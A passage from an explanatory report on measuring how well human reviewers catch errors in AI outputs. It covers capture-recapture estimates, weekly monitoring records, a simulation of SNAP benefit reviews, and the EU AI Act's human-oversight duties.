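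The formula assumes that Anna is no more likely to find an error that Ben found than one he missed. This is usually false, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, and 40 of them can be found only with an exhibit that neither reviewer has. Of the other 60, Anna finds two-thirds and Ben finds half. They again find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. They have found 50 errors between them, so they think 10 remain when 50 actually remain.

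More generally, if $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two reviewers' chances of catching a particular error, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\overline{d_A} \times \overline{d_B}}{\overline{d_A d_B}}$$

where a bar means the average over all errors. If both reviewers do well on the same errors and badly on the same errors, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. In the example, it is $100 \times (0.4 \times 0.3)/0.2 = 60$.

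Removing one reviewer's blind spot is enough to correct the estimate. If Ben has every exhibit and catches half of all 100 errors, he finds 50, including 20 of the 40 errors Anna found. The estimate is then $40 \times 50/20 = 100$, which is right even though Anna still can't see 40 of the errors. So the company should give one reviewer fuller sources instead of asking two people to read the same incomplete file.

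The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"* describes an earlier attempt to count citations by searching for them both by label and by name. Writers need only one of the two, so only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, which inflated the estimate. The same would happen if Anna concentrated on dates and Ben on definitions. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 5 of the 10 errors that only Ben reported were correct passages, removing them would lower the estimated total to 50, with 5 errors still unfound instead of 10.

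### Records that can reveal a failing review

Audits are slow and expensive, so the company also needs signs of trouble that it can watch every week. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining correction rates, the reasons for rejections, and the time spent on reviews, because a declaration that oversight exists doesn't prove that it does. Each record can have an innocent explanation:

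| Record | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | It rises towards 100% | The AI has improved |
| Review time | Reviewers approve long documents in seconds | The documents are routine and the reviewers are practised |
| Overrides | Later checks show that many were wrong | The reviewer gets the hardest documents |
| Inputs | New clients, laws or document types appear | The AI handles them just as well |

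Approval rates are particularly hard to interpret on their own. The reviewer in the running example corrects 40 of the 80 errors in the queue and spoils about 2 correct documents, so the approval rate is 95.8%. A reviewer who corrected 10 errors and spoiled 32 correct documents would have the same rate. The company can tell the two reviewers apart by checking all 42 changes thoroughly, which costs about $2,500 a month.

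That still leaves the errors that reviewers approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI to check for rubber-stamping, and asking reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree. A useful reason would cite the page of the exhibit that contains the definition, since an auditor can look it up in a minute. A box that says "checked" would add little. Seeding errors is usually a quicker way to measure the catch rate than waiting for enough real ones.

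Complaints are another incomplete record. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an appeals process by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. A fall in complaints could mean that the AI has improved or that the complaint form has become harder to find.

By combining reviewers' error counts, an organisation can notice a system-wide fault that would look like bad luck to one reviewer. Suppose five reviewers each read 500 documents a week and catch half of the errors. At a 1% error rate, each catches an average of 2.5 errors a week. If a faulty update doubles the error rate, each catches about 5. But a reviewer will catch 5 or more in about one ordinary week in nine, so that count is weak evidence of a fault. For the whole team, the average rises from 12.5 to 25, and a total of 25 or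 more would occur by chance in only about one week in 800.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. Schlicker and colleagues, whose participants mostly failed to notice when an AI's performance collapsed, think hospitals and developers are better placed to find such faults. Hospitals and developers can track changes in how common a condition is and in which groups of patients the system is used for. The company could similarly count its documents by client, legal system and type, and investigate when the mix changes.

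Even the total number of errors the team reports can be misleading, because it depends on the catch rate as well as the error rate. If the error rate doubles while tired reviewers catch half the share they used to, they will report the same number of errors as before. Only an audit or a set of seeded errors would show that both rates had changed.

### Reviewing cases that the AI did not flag

The SNAP audits also let researchers compare review arrangements before anyone builds them. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 federal law will require a state to pay part of the cost of benefits if its payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. In a simulation published in November 2026, Chohlas-Wood used the audit records to compare three ways of checking cases before payment.

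In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers check certain parts of the riskiest cases, such as income. In AI-based review, a language model flags specific discrepancies in the file, and reviewers check only those. In the combined arrangement, reviewers check the AI's flags first, then do ordinary reviews of the unflagged cases in order of risk.

The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, and one in five of its flags is false. It can't flag income from a job the applicant never reported. Reviewers spend five minutes on a flag and correct 80% of the real errors. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time.

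Twenty-seven states and other jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. AI-based review brought 19 of them below it, risk-based review 25, and the combination 26. Where both risk-based review and the combination succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. Massachusetts was still above the threshold after AI-based review had caught every error it could detect there.

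The combination also depended less on how good the AI was:

| Assumption | Below 6% with AI-based review | Below 6% with combined review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| The AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| The AI flags 60% of detectable errors instead of 80% | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 80% | 17 | 24 |

If the AI misses the only error in a case, a reviewer may still find it, because cases without flags remain eligible for ordinary review. Flagged cases get no further search, so if the reviewer fails to correct a flagged error, it remains. This is why weaker reviewers hurt the combination's results more than weaker AI detection did. A different version, which also let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold but usually cost more.

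The simulation involved no real AI or reviewers, so its results are only as reliable as its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers do as well on cases the AI has passed as on cases it has never seen. The eye-tracking study of breast screening found that they don't. Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates for ordinary review but not lower ones. If reviewers are less careful when the AI finds nothing, the combination will depend more on the AI's detection than the table suggests.

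Errors are also much more common in SNAP than at the company. Reading all 9,000 of the company's unescalated documents would be worth the cost only if an uncaught error cost more than about $10,000. A company whose errors cost less can still use its audit sample to check whether the error rate among its unescalated documents has changed.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for enabling human oversight. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before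 anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products already covered by EU safety law. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and its original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use by the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI system used only to draft commercial contracts would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

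Organisations that use high-risk systems will have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system operates, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These logs may help an investigator reconstruct a fault, but they won't necessarily show whether a reviewer opened the right source.

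Neither article requires anyone to measure a catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which is different from controlling it. They also object that this duty falls on the provider, although the bias partly depends on conditions in the organisation using the system. A provider that puts a warning on the screen still can't give a reviewer more time. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), tests of compliance could range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An organisation could pass a checklist even if its reviewer catches almost no errors.

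The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also relies on human review without setting a catch rate. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention in certain important, fully automated decisions about them. SNAP comes closer, because federal rules require states to measure the error rate of their payments on a random sample, and states with high rates will soon have to pay for them. But that rate combines the mistakes of caseworkers, computers and reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers caught. The nearest equivalent to a measured catch rate is in airport security, where screeners are scored on how well they detect projected threats.

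Laux and Ruschemeier warn that automation bias will be hard to prove in many decisions because nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by asking the organisation for its reviewers' results on seeded errors, because the organisation already knows the right answers.
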